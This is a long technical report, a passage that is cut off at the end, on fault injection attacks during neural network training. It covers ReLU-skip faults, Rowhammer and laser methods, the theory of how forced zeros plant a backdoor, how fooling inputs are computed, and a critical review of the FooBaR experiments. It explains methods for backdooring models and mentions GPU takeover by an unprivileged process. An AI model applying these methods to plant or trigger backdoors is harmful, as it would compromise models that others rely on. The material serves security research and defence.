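# Fault injection attacks on neural network training

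## What a fault in a training computation is

A fault injection attack on neural network training changes what a network learns by causing errors in the computer that trains it. At chosen moments, the attacker makes the processor compute a wrong number or skip an instruction, and training continues from the incorrect result. The attacker does not change the training examples or their labels. If the attack works, the trained network handles ordinary inputs about as well as it would have without the attack, but it also contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker prepares.

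A fault is a wrong value or a skipped step in a computation, whether accidental or deliberate. According to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering large training runs from failures, a hardware fault that reaches the software may have no effect, crash the program, or corrupt data without warning (silent data corruption). An attacker needs silent corruption that changes the network in a particular way.

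### One step of training

A small network that sorts images of handwritten digits into ten classes, for example, receives each image as a list of pixel values, x. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the pixels by its own weights, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation. For the whole layer, the pre-activations are z = W₁x + b₁. An activation function then turns these into activations, a. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The second layer computes another weighted sum, s = W₂a + b₂, to give one score per digit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities p that add up to one. These steps together are called the forward pass.

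The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is. For classification, it is usually −log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class, so it is near zero when the network is confident and right.

The backward pass then works from the output towards the input and calculates the gradients, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight changed a little. For the second layer the gradient is (p − t)aᵀ, where t is a list with a 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the others. This formula includes the activation a, so a wrong activation in the forward pass yields a wrong gradient even if the backward pass runs correctly. Finally, the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights, moves each weight a short distance against its gradient: W ← W − ηg, where η is the learning rate.

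In practice each step uses a batch of examples, perhaps 64, and averages their gradients. One pass through all the batches is an epoch, and training normally runs for several. Fine-tuning runs the same loop starting from an already trained network, typically with a new last layer and new data. Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights over the image. The activations that such a layer produces for one input form an array called a feature map.

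A fault could strike any of these numbers, and they survive for very different lengths of time.

| Value | Survives until | What one wrong value leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | the activation function has run | a wrong activation, unless ReLU turns both the right and the wrong number into zero |
| Activation | the backward pass of the same step has used it | wrong scores, a wrong loss and wrong gradients |
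| Gradient | the weight update at the end of the step | a wrong update, possibly in earlier layers too |
| Optimiser state | the end of the run, though every step dilutes it | distorted updates over many steps |
| Weight | the end of the run, and after that in the saved model | every later step starts from the wrong place |

Hugging Face's *Visualize and understand GPU memory in PyTorch* (2024) shows this pattern in a language model's memory use during training. The weights stay in memory throughout, the activations accumulate during the forward pass and are gradually freed during the backward pass, and the gradients are freed after the update.

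The backward pass needs the activations, and PyTorch's *Graph-based CPU Offloading for TorchTitan Frontier Model Training* (2026) describes either keeping them in memory or recomputing them to save space. If a fault corrupts an activation when it is first computed, the fault may not recur when the activation is recomputed. The loss would then reflect the wrong value, while some of the gradients would come from the right one.

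A faulty gradient can also affect later steps through the optimiser's state. The popular optimiser Adam stores two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, which Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* lists as momentum and variance. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) used the common settings of 0.9 for the first average and 0.999 for the second. With these settings, an abnormally large gradient loses half its influence on the first average in about seven steps, but takes nearly 700 to do so on the second. Adam divides by the square root of the second average, so the affected weight moves too slowly long after the fault.

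### How a momentary fault becomes permanent

For example, suppose two hidden neurons have activations 2 and 1, each feeds the correct class through a weight of 0.5, and the only other class has a score of 0. The correct class then scores 1.5, and softmax gives it a probability of 0.82. With a learning rate of 0.1, the update raises the two weights to 0.536 and 0.518, respectively.

If a fault forces the first activation to zero for this one step, the score drops to 0.5 and the probability to 0.62. The first weight's gradient is zero because its activation was zero, so that weight stays at 0.5. The second weight rises to 0.538 because the error is larger. The false zero disappears within the step, but both weights now differ from their fault-free values, and the next step starts from there. In general, if a fault changes the gradient from g to g′, simple gradient descent displaces the weights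 by −η(g′ − g), and they stay displaced even if the fault is not repeated.

Altenbernd and colleagues saw such displacement in a language model. Bit flips during matrix multiplication left the weights different from those of an otherwise identical run without faults, often with no visible loss of quality. This happened whichever part of the computation the flips hit.

A permanent trace in the weights is still far from a backdoor, because later steps on clean data pull the weights back towards values that classify that data well. *On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, 2022) identifies this self-correction as one of the two main obstacles to an attack. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) injected random faults into small language models and found that the outcome depends on where the fault occurs. Some faults caused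 a jump in the loss that further training gradually removed, while others barely changed the loss at first but did the most harm by the end. An attacker can make the small displacements add up by repeating the fault and tying it to something consistent, such as one class of examples.

### Kinds of fault and ways of causing them

In a bit flip, one stored bit changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, and the effect depends heavily on which bit it is. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 bits for the digits. Flipping a single exponent bit can turn 2.43 into 622.08 (Breier, Hou and colleagues, *DeepLaser*, 2018). In an instruction skip, the processor passes over one instruction and goes on to the next. A cleared register is one of the processor's small working stores set to zero.

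One fault can cause another. In the DeepLaser experiment, a laser pulse made a microcontroller skip a jump instruction. The chip then ran the code that clears the output registers, so ReLU returned zero regardless of its input. Any fault with this effect is a ReLU-skip fault.

A fault's effect depends on where it occurs as well as what kind it is. *SNIFF* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2020) considers faults in each part of a neuron's arithmetic. A fault in the neuron's output reaches every neuron in the next layer, whereas a fault in a single weight or product affects only the neuron it belongs to.

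Breier and Hou (2022), in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?*, survey the means of causing faults:

- A voltage or clock glitch disturbs the chip's power supply or timing signal for a moment; it is cheap but gives little control over where the fault lands.
- An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil near the chip induces stray currents in one region of it, with no need to open the package.
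- A laser focused on the bare silicon is very precise and repeatable, but the attacker first has to open the package.
- Rowhammer needs no equipment at all: a program accesses rows of memory so often that cells in a neighbouring row lose charge and their bits flip.

A wrong value in a register lasts very briefly, while one in memory lasts until the program overwrites it. Memory often has error-correcting code (ECC), extra stored bits that let it detect or repair some bit flips. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that ECC does not protect against errors that arise in the arithmetic itself.

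### Data poisoning and faults at inference

Data poisoning is the better-known way to plant a backdoor during training. The attacker changes examples or labels, for instance by adding a small pattern to some images and relabelling them, and the network learns to associate the pattern with the new label. The altered examples are in the dataset, where an auditor can look for them, and a victim who trains on clean data from a trusted source faces little risk from poisoning.

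A fault attack gets around that precaution because it leaves the stored data clean and corrupts the computation instead. If a fault makes all the first layer's ReLUs return zero while the machine processes an 8, the later layers train on a blank pattern with the label "8", much as if someone had inserted a poisoned example partway through the network.

Faults can also hit a finished network at inference, while it is in use. An attacker can plant a backdoor then by flipping bits of the weights in memory, but *DeepVenom* (Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues) notes that reloading the weights from storage removes it. Comparing the weights in memory with the stored copy would also expose it. Neither step helps if the fault happened during training, because the stored copy then contains the backdoor too, and the victim's checksum is computed from that copy.

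Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of the attacker's inputs that the model assigns to the class the attacker wants, called the target class. A benign model, the same network trained without faults, would also assign some of these inputs to the target class, so the ASR means little without a comparison. In *FooBaR*, Breier, Hou and colleagues (2021) therefore count an attack as non-trivial only if the benign model would have classified the input differently.

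### What an attacker can see and change

Physical access offers the widest choice of faults. The attacker in FooBaR watches the training examples as they enter the machine and injects a fault when one from the target class comes up. After training, the attacker recovers some of the weights, for instance from the device's physical emissions, to compute inputs that exploit the backdoor. But training mostly happens on servers that few people can physically reach. FooBaR acknowledges this and expects a real attacker to work remotely, but Breier and Hou's survey a year later found no remote method for most combinations of fault and device.

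An attacker may instead run another process on the same machine, for example as another customer of a cloud provider. The attacker in DeepVenom has no special privileges and no control over the victim's training. It knows which public model the victim is fine-tuning and for what task, has a small public sample of the data, and can infer from cache activity roughly when an iteration begins. It then uses Rowhammer to change weights in main memory. Cai, Zhang and Yao make a stronger assumption, that an attacker with no prior knowledge of the dataset can inject faults into the feature maps of one particular label. They do not explain how the attacker would gain this ability.

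Rowhammer also restricts which bits such an attacker can change. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of vulnerable memory cells, which are in different places on every device, and hammering also flips some bits the attacker doesn't want to change. Flips used to be even rarer on graphics processors (GPUs), which do most training. But in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC switched off, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack. Even with ECC on, one card had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and the team showed that an unprivileged process could exploit such errors to take over the system. All four cards use GDDR6 memory, so the result may not hold for accelerators with other kinds of memory.

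That takeover gives a neighbour control of the software, and with it the ability to read and change every example, label and weight at any time. Hardware faults become unnecessary, since a line of code can set an activation to zero more reliably than a laser can, and FooBaR acknowledges that software could insert its backdoor. Because this attacker could also edit the weights directly, the reason to corrupt activations instead would have to be concealment.

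### A short history

Fault attacks were developed in cryptography. In 1997, Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton showed that a single computing error could break a common implementation of the RSA cryptosystem. The same year, Biham and Shamir published differential fault analysis, which works against most symmetric ciphers. Both attacks use faulty results to narrow down the secret key. For RSA, one correct and one faulty signature are enough (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026, *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*).

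Neural networks became a target twenty years later. In 2017 Liu and colleagues simulated attacks that changed a network's internal parameters, in one version just a single bias, to make it misclassify inputs. The DeepLaser experiment of 2018 caused faults in a physical chip. Both studies attacked networks that were already trained, as did most later work, although the aim shifted from reducing a network's accuracy to controlling its answers. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) used Rowhammer on actual hardware to put a backdoor into a trained classifier.

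FooBaR applied the idea to training in the same year, using ReLU-skip faults simulated in software. Cai, Zhang and Yao followed in 2022 with the first study of memory faults during training, using bit flips modelled on Rowhammer. DeepVenom then carried out such an attack on real machines. DeepBaR (2024) returned to skipped instructions, on the grounds that a voltage or clock glitch is simpler to arrange than Rowhammer. In a later attack by Hommes and colleagues, the backdoor is already in the model, and a fault during inference activates it.

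## Theory: what a network learns when ReLUs are forced to zero

If the attacker zeroes a whole layer of ReLUs whenever a training image belongs to the target class, the later layers learn to associate an all-zero input with that class. What exactly they learn depends on which layer the fault hits and how many of its ReLUs it zeroes.

### A blank last layer

The algebra is simplest when the zeroed layer is the last one before the output. The scores are s = W₂a + b₂, so if every activation is zero, they equal the biases b₂ whatever the image shows. The gradient on the output weights, (p − t)aᵀ, is also zero, but the gradient on the biases is p − t, which has no factor of a. A faulted example therefore leaves the output weights unchanged and moves only the output biases, raising the one for the target class and lowering the others.

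Suppose there are three classes, all biases start at zero and the learning rate is 0.1. The update is then:

| Class | Bias before | Probability p | Label t | Gradient p − t | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.333 | 1 | −0.667 | 0.067 |
| Second | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.033 |
| Third | 0 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 | −0.033 |

If nothing else moved the biases, about 75 such updates would bring the target's probability on a blank signal to 90%. Real training is slower because each step averages over a batch and the clean examples also move the biases.

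Training on clean examples doesn't necessarily undo the change, however. A clean image produces non-zero activations, which the output weights can multiply to cancel a raised bias. If the target's bias has gone up by 3, training can adjust the weights to subtract 3 from the target's score whenever the image belongs to another class. On a blank signal the activations are all zero, so the weights subtract nothing and the full bias remains. The network can therefore contain the backdoor and still classify clean images accurately.

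In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) calculated what normally trained image classifiers output when the signal at a late layer is zero. The outputs were close to the class frequencies in the training data, which are the best guess a network can make without information about the input. With ten equally common classes, that means about 10% each. Under attack, every zero signal in training is paired with the target label, so the best guess for a zero signal becomes the target class.

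Kang and colleagues also found that unfamiliar inputs, such as heavily rotated or noisy images, tend to produce weak signals in the late layers, so the biases dominate the output. An infected model might therefore tend to assign unfamiliar images to the target class, even when no attacker has prepared them. That would make the attack easier to carry out but also easier to notice. This prediction is only an extrapolation from uninfected networks, and even there the pattern had exceptions, including adversarial inputs (images altered on purpose to cause a mistake).

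### Faults in an early layer

With another layer in between, the scores become s = W₃a₂ + b₃, where a₂ = ReLU(W₂a₁ + b₂). Zeroing the first layer's outputs gives a₂ = ReLU(b₂). This vector is the same for every faulted image, though no longer all zeros, and the later layers learn to map it to the target class.

More of the network now learns. W₂ still gets no gradient because its input a₁ is zero, but W₃ does wherever a₂ is positive. For example, if b₂ = (0.2, −0.1), then a₂ = (0.2, 0). If the three scores again start equal, the weight from the first of these neurons to the target class rises by 0.1 × 0.667 × 0.2 = 0.013, and the target's output bias rises by 0.067 as before.

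If the hidden biases are all exactly zero, as they may be at the start of training, a₂ is zero too. PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, as a developer confirms in the forum thread *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*. The faulted examples then change only the output biases until other examples raise some hidden biases above zero.

### Faults in part of a layer

An attacker who can fault only some of a layer's neurons cannot force the layer's entire output to zero, but the network can still learn to associate zeros in those neurons with the target class.

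Bayes' rule gives an idea of how strong this evidence can be. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, the attacker faults half the target-class examples, and the chosen neurons all fall silent together on 1% of clean images of any class. Silence then occurs in 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 50.5% of target-class examples and 1% of the rest. The probability that a silent example belongs to the target class is

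0.1 × 0.505 / (0.1 × 0.505 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.85,

compared with 0.10 if there were no faults. The result depends heavily on how rare natural silence is. A single neuron that is silent on half of all clean images would raise the probability only to 0.14. A large group is rarely silent all at once, so faulting more neurons makes a more distinctive signal.

The network has to store this association indirectly, because the weights leaving the chosen neurons get zero gradient on faulted examples. Faulted examples raise the target's bias and its weights from the neurons that are still active. On clean examples of other classes, the chosen neurons are mostly active, and training compensates by making their weights to the target negative. Silencing these neurons later removes their negative contribution, so the target's score rises.

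The Bayes calculation leaves out that the working neurons may still be enough to recognise a faulted 8. If they are, the error p − t is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from the neurons forced to zero. The association should therefore be strongest when the faults remove enough of the signal to make the image hard to classify.

### Why dropout does not plant a backdoor

Dropout, a standard training technique, also sets neurons to zero, choosing them at random at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one of them. These zeros are equally common in every class, so by Bayes' rule, observing them leaves the probability of a class at its prior of 10%. A fault attack does harm because its zeros are linked to the label.

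*Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2020) creates this link deliberately in software. On a random subset of training batches, the attack drops one chosen neuron in the second-to-last layer and replaces the true labels with the target label. It also leaves dropout running after training, at a rate of 0.1%, so that the neuron is occasionally dropped by chance. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), and by 1.1 on CelebA (faces).

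On CIFAR-10, about 46% of test images received the target label at least once in 500 queries, 80% in 1,500 and 92% in 2,500. These rates are close to the 45%, 80% and 93% expected if a tenth of the images belong to the target class and the rest get the target label exactly when the neuron drops out. So the network seems to have given the target label almost every time the neuron dropped out.

This shows that a network can learn to associate a neuron's zero output with a label, but faults alone could achieve less by zeroing one neuron. Salem and colleagues changed the labels on images of every class, so the zeroed neuron was the only clue to the new label. A fault attack leaves the labels correct, and the rest of the network provides plenty of other clues to them.

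### The backward pass after a forced zero

The effects described so far are in the layers after the silenced one. How the faults affect the weights that precede that layer depends on a detail of the software.

In the backward pass, ReLU lets the gradient through for neurons that were active and blocks it for neurons that were not. The program therefore needs a mask, a record of which neurons were active. For neuron j in the first layer of the two-layer network, the gradient on its incoming weights is

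mⱼ · (W₂ᵀ(p − t))ⱼ · x,

where mⱼ is 1 if the neuron counts as active and 0 if it does not.

The program can compute the mask from either the stored pre-activation or the ReLU's output. The forum thread *Understanding Autograd + ReLU(inplace = True)* explains that the output is normally enough because it is zero exactly when the pre-activation is zero or negative. A ReLU-skip fault breaks this rule by making the output zero even when the pre-activation is positive.

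Suppose a faulted neuron has a pre-activation of 2 and feeds only the target class, through a weight of 0.5. With the same p − t as in the table above, the gradient at its output is 0.5 × (−0.667) = −0.333. The neuron's incoming weight from a pixel of brightness 0.6 then has a gradient of −0.2 and rises by 0.02 if the mask comes from the pre-activation, but does not change if the mask comes from the faulted output.

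Common software mostly computes the ReLU gradient from the ReLU's output rather than its input. Debian's *derivatives.yaml*, a copy of the file that defines PyTorch's gradient rules, uses the output. oneAPI's *ReLUBackprop*, part of a programming standard for processors and accelerators, offers both options and defaults to the output. TensorFlow's *tf.raw_ops.ReluGrad* accepts either, and its documentation states that "both work equivalently", which is true only if the hardware computes ReLU correctly.

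The choice of mask probably matters more for stealth than for the backdoor, because the output biases move in the same way under either mask. If the mask is computed from the output, a fully faulted layer and all the layers before it learn nothing from the faulted examples, so they train on fewer images of the target class. With a mask computed from the pre-activation, these layers keep strengthening the features that favour the target class, even though the fault sets the faulted layer's outputs to zero. In FooBaR, Breier and colleagues programmed the backward pass themselves but did not specify which mask they used, so someone repeating the simulation could get somewhat different results.

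### Why the attacker must spare some examples

Faulting every target-class example would create the strongest link between zeroed activations and the target class, but the network would then never train on a target-class image with its activations intact. At test time, an ordinary 8 would produce non-zero activations, which the later layers had been trained to associate only with the other nine labels.

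Training on the other classes makes the problem worse. On a clean example from one of them, the gradient on each of the target's output weights is the target's probability times an activation. Neither can be negative, so each such update lowers those weights or leaves them unchanged. Clean examples of the target class would normally raise them again. Without those examples, the network learns to treat any nonzero activation as evidence against an 8.

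A partial attack does gradual damage. With ten equally common classes and no faults, the target class makes up 10% of the examples with an intact signal. This share falls to 5.3% if the attacker faults half of the target-class examples, and to 1.1% if the attacker faults nine tenths. For an ideal classifier, the odds of the target against any other class shrink by factors of 2 and 10 respectively, so ambiguous images are the first to be misclassified. If the target is 8, an image that was 20 times as likely to be an 8 as a 3 is still twice as likely to be an 8 after the heavier attack, so the classifier gets it right.

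Breier and colleagues faulted a random half of the target-class examples. *DeepBaR* faulted up to 90%, but it fine-tuned networks that had already learned the same classes from clean data. These networks presumably needed fewer clean examples than a network trained from scratch.

### Finding an input that silences the same neurons

To use the backdoor, the attacker needs an input that makes the faulted neurons output zero without another fault. If the attacker faulted the first layer, this fooling input x must keep their pre-activations at or below zero:

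wⱼ · x + bⱼ ≤ 0 for every faulted neuron j, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Each condition restricts the possible images to one side of a flat boundary. The fooling inputs are the images that satisfy every condition.

Take an image with two pixels and two faulted neurons, whose pre-activations are

- x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.2 for the first neuron,
- −x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 for the second.

The first neuron's pre-activation is zero or negative if x₂ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 0.1, and the second's is if x₂ ≤ x₁ + 0.1. Both conditions hold in a wedge that starts at (0, 0.1) and widens to the right. The point (0.6, 0.5) lies inside the wedge and gives both neurons a pre-activation of −0.2. An attacker who wants the result to look like the image (0.9, 0.2) can raise the second pixel to 0.55 and leave the first unchanged.

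A black image, (0, 0), does not fully silence the layer here, because the first neuron still outputs its bias of 0.2. In general, a black image reduces each neuron's pre-activation to its bias, so it silences the layer if the biases are negative and nearly silences it if they are small. Breier and colleagues point out that a victim could easily block black images, so they looked for fooling inputs that resemble other pictures.

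Each additional faulted neuron adds a constraint on the attacker's input. For example, if a third neuron has pre-activation x₁ + x₂, only the black image silences it. The black image does not silence the first neuron, so no input silences all three. Faulting more neurons teaches the network a stronger association but makes it harder to find an input that exploits it.

Satisfying the conditions also does not guarantee the target label. If the attacker faulted only part of the layer, the other neurons still respond to the fooling input and may push the output towards another class.

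### Why convolution can leave no solution

To silence one filter (grid of weights) in a convolutional layer, an input has to make the filter's value before the ReLU zero or negative at every position. For example, a filter might compute xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁ + 0.1 for each pair of neighbours in a row of pixels. An input silences this filter only if each pixel is at least 0.1 brighter than the one before. Brightness ranges from 0 to 1, so this is possible for a row of up to 11 pixels but not for a longer one.

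A second filter can rule out even short rows. If it computes xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ + 0.1, its ReLU outputs zero only if each pixel is at least 0.1 darker than the one before, which contradicts the first filter's condition. Filters that detect opposite edges are common in image networks, but if these two had zero or negative biases, a uniform grey image would make both ReLUs output zero.

The convolutional network in FooBaR had five filters, each applied at 196 overlapping positions. Breier and colleagues found fooling inputs after faulting one or two filters, but none after faulting three or more. The latter result rules out only inputs that silence the faulted neurons exactly. An input that nearly silences them might still produce the target label.

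### Why deeper layers are harder

If the attacker faults a deeper layer, its pre-activations depend on the image through earlier ReLUs, so the boundaries are no longer flat. The solutions can then form separate pieces, even when the image is a single pixel x. Suppose two first-layer neurons output ReLU(x − 0.6) and ReLU(0.4 − x), and a second-layer neuron subtracts both from a bias of 0.1. The second-layer neuron outputs zero when x is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, but not in between, so a point halfway between two solutions may not be a solution.

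Each earlier ReLU is either on or off, and each combination gives a different set of linear conditions. With 128 neurons in the first layer, there are up to 2¹²⁸ combinations. A solver can sometimes discard most of them quickly, but this is not guaranteed.

*DeepBaR* avoids the problem by accepting an approximate solution. It starts from an ordinary image and runs gradient descent on the pixels instead of the weights. The loss penalises both any activation that remains in the faulted layer and visible differences from the original image. This works at any depth, but the descent can get stuck before all the layer's activations reach zero.

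### Other activation functions

ReLU suits the attacker because it outputs exactly zero for half of all possible pre-activations. Breier and colleagues suggest that the attack could extend to other activation functions but expect fewer usable inputs. The size of the reduction depends on the function. The table uses an arbitrary tolerance that allows any output within 0.05 of zero.

| Activation function | Gives exactly zero at | Gives an output within 0.05 of zero at |
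|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 and below | 0.05 and below |
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.01 below zero) | 0 only | −5 to 0.05 |
| Sigmoid | no value | about −2.9 and below |
| Tanh | 0 only | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| GELU | 0 only | about −1.9 and below, or −0.11 to 0.09 |
| SiLU | 0 only | about −4.5 and below, or −0.11 to 0.10 |

Leaky ReLU changes little, since a moderately negative pre-activation still gives an output close to zero. With sigmoid, the boundaries stay flat but move, so the fooling input has to push each neuron's pre-activation well below zero. With tanh, a fooling input is much harder to find, because every faulted neuron needs a pre-activation in a narrow range.

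Current language models mostly use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU. These also give almost zero for strongly negative pre-activations, so the basic idea still applies. The backward pass differs because the gradient rules in Debian's copy of PyTorch use the stored input for GELU and SiLU, as they do for leaky ReLU in its usual form. After a forced zero, the weights before the faulted layer would keep learning from the faulted examples.

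A language model's structure is probably a bigger obstacle to the attack than its activation function. Each block adds its output to a signal that also bypasses the block, so later layers still receive information when a fault zeroes one layer's activations. Even a fully faulted layer therefore behaves like the partly faulted layer above, because the network still has plenty of other clues to the correct answer. The attacker also cannot adjust text as smoothly as pixels. A fooling input would have to consist of whole tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so the attacker would have to search for a suitable combination instead of solving a set of linear conditions.

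## Simulation in small networks: the FooBaR experiments

FooBaR was the first experiment to plant a backdoor by silencing ReLUs during training. Breier and colleagues posted the paper in 2021, and *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* later published it. They trained small networks on MNIST while forcing chosen ReLUs to zero, then computed images meant to make the finished networks output a digit of their choice. They simulated the faults in a training program they wrote from scratch and did not fault a physical machine.

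### What the attacker has to be able to do

A simulation can easily recognise target-class images and zero the chosen ReLUs in time. The program reads the label and overwrites the ReLU outputs, so every fault hits the right neuron at the right time and disturbs nothing else. A physical attacker would have to recognise the images and time the faults correctly, and do so for a very large number of faults.

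After training, the attacker needs to know some of the first layer's weights and biases, but none of the later layers' weights. To compute an image that silences a first-layer neuron, the attacker needs that neuron's 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, and its bias. For 12 neurons, this comes to 9,420 of the 111,146 parameters in FooBaR's main network, or about 8.5%.

### The main experiment

The main network has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons and ten softmax outputs. For each run, Breier and colleagues picked a target digit and a share of the first layer's ReLUs, from 10% to 100% in steps of ten. They then set the outputs of those ReLUs to zero for a random half of the target digit's training images. They chose half because it left accuracy almost intact, and they left open whether fewer images would work. Ten digits and ten shares gave 100 infected networks.

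The FooBaR experiments always targeted neurons in order, starting with the first, on the grounds that the order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary. That is true on average, but each combination of digit and share had only one network, so the results can't show how much the outcome depends on which neurons the faults hit.

The paper is inconsistent about how many neurons these were. In one place Breier and colleagues equate 10% of the 128 neurons with 25, but a figure caption correctly gives 12 for 10% and 25 for 20%. The abstract's claim of high success with "as little as 25 neurons" therefore refers to a fifth of the layer.

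The next step was to compute fooling images. Breier and colleagues first tried starting from digits. They altered a handwritten 4 so that a network with 10% of its ReLUs faulted labelled it 7 with more than 90% confidence. But digits give some attacks a head start, since a 1 already looks more like a 7 than like an 8. For the main experiment they used five icons from an open-source set instead. An integer-programming solver looked for an image that

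- kept the pre-activation of every faulted neuron at or below zero, and
- kept every pixel within 0.7 of the same pixel in the icon.

They computed two images per icon, with different total brightness, and two more with no icon. That made 12 images per network and 1,200 in total.

A tolerance of 0.7 is very loose when brightness runs from 0 to 1. A black pixel can rise to 0.7 and a white one can fall to 0.3, so the background can end up brighter than the icon. A uniform mid-grey image is within 0.7 of every picture. The condition therefore doesn't guarantee any resemblance, although Breier and colleagues found that their images still looked like the icons.

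### Success rates and accuracy

When 25 or more neurons were faulted, the infected networks mostly classified 60% to 100% of the fooling images as the target digit, with high confidence. Each network's rate is based on at most 12 images, so a single image changes it by at least eight percentage points.

The solver found no image in 34 of the 1,200 cases. According to Breier and colleagues, these failures occurred when they faulted the whole layer. They did so in only 120 cases, so an attacker who faults the whole layer would fail to find an image about 28% of the time. The success rates cover only images that the solver produced, so they exclude these failures.

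In the whole-layer results, twelve fooling images also provide no more information than one. With the whole layer blank, the network must give every fooling image the same label with the same confidence, so the success rate can only be 0% or 100%.

On ordinary test digits, the infected networks scored between 96.9% and 98%, compared with about 97.3% for a benign network. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so sampling error alone is around 0.3 points in either direction, and retraining the same network from different starting weights would add more variation. An owner would have no reason to suspect any of these scores.

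However, overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. A five-point drop in accuracy on the target digit would lower the overall score by only half a point. Breier and colleagues report that accuracy on each digit was also indistinguishable from normal, which is stronger evidence. This result fits the theory, since most MNIST digits are clear enough that the network would still classify them correctly if the target's odds were halved.

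### The convolutional network

Breier and colleagues ran a second, smaller experiment on a network that begins with a convolutional layer. The layer's five filters, each a 3 × 3 grid of weights, move across the image two pixels at a time and produce 980 activations. They trained five infected networks, silencing one more filter each time. The target was always the digit 8, which had average success rates in the main experiment.

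| Filters silenced | Share of ReLUs | Fooling images found | Images labelled 8 | Average confidence when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12 of 12 | 8 | 95% |
| 2 | 40% | 12 of 12 | 12 | 97% |
| 3, 4 or 5 | 60%, 80% or 100% | none | none | – |

Convolution makes the weights much easier to steal. A filter uses the same nine weights and one bias everywhere in the image, so the attacker needs to know only ten numbers to force its output to zero. The obstacle is finding an image that does this. Breier and colleagues added the filters in a fixed order, so they tried only one of the ten possible sets of three. They note that a different set might have had a solution.

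Twelve images from one network are also a small sample. Even if the images were independent, 8 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a true success rate between about 39% and 86%. They are not fully independent, since most of them share an icon with another image.

The five infected networks scored between 96.8% and 97.2% on ordinary digits, all below the benign network's 97.3%. The attack might slightly reduce accuracy, but even if the faults made no difference, the benign network would score highest of the six about one time in six.

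### Would a benign network give the same answers?

To find out how a benign network responds to fooling images, Breier and colleagues treated some of its neurons as if an attacker had faulted them and computed 12 images that silence those neurons. A benign network has no target digit, so they recorded the digit it predicted most often and its mean confidence. The last column below was calculated for this report to check the reported confidences.

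| Neurons silenced | Share of images given the most common label | Reported mean confidence | Lowest possible mean over all 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.092 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.035 | 0.050 |
| 38 | 0.33 | 0.057 | 0.033 |
| 51 | 0.50 | 0.074 | 0.050 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.023 | 0.050 |
| 76 | 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| 89 | 0.67 | 0.073 | 0.067 |
| 102 | 0.50 | 0.059 | 0.050 |
| 115 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
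| 128 | 1.00 | 0.092 | 0.100 |

These confidences cannot match the table's label, because the largest of ten softmax outputs is always at least 0.1 and nine of the ten reported means are below that.

Breier and colleagues may have averaged the most common digit's probability over all 12 images, including those where the network chose a different digit. That could produce lower values, but none below the figures in the last column, and three rows are below those. The numbers may measure something else, such as the gap between the two highest probabilities, or they may be wrong. In any case, they can't support the claim that benign networks respond to such images with very low confidence. The claim is still plausible when the whole layer is silent, since the results of Kang and colleagues suggest about 10% per digit for a blank signal.

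The shares in the second column are more useful, since they don't depend on confidence. A benign network gives each image one label, so its success rate averaged over all ten possible targets is exactly 10%, whatever the images are. The infected networks mostly reached 60% to 100% across the ten targets. That gap is far too large for small samples to explain, so the simulated faults planted an association with the target class.

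But the 10% average hides large differences between digits. Breier and colleagues observed that the benign network strongly tended to label these images 5 or 8. Without any faults, an attacker could have succeeded often when aiming for one of those digits, but very rarely when aiming for a 3.

This tendency weakens the evidence from the convolutional experiment, whose only target was 8. Its success rate with one filter silenced, 8 of 12, equals the highest share in the table for a partly silenced layer. Convolutional networks may not share the tendency, but the control covers only the fully connected network. The high confidence of the successes suggests a backdoor, and the 12 successes out of 12 with two filters silenced are harder to attribute to the tendency. Testing a benign convolutional network in the same way would have settled whether the tendency explains the results.

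### Fooling a network without any faults

The more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with ordinary attacks on clean networks, which can also reach very high success rates. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, applied the same kind of solver to normally trained MNIST networks. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network classify a 0 as a 5 or a 6 as a 1, and required the wrong digit's score to be at least 20% higher than any other. Changing two or three pixels was often enough. The method also worked when no pixel could change by more than 0.2, but it then had to alter more pixels.

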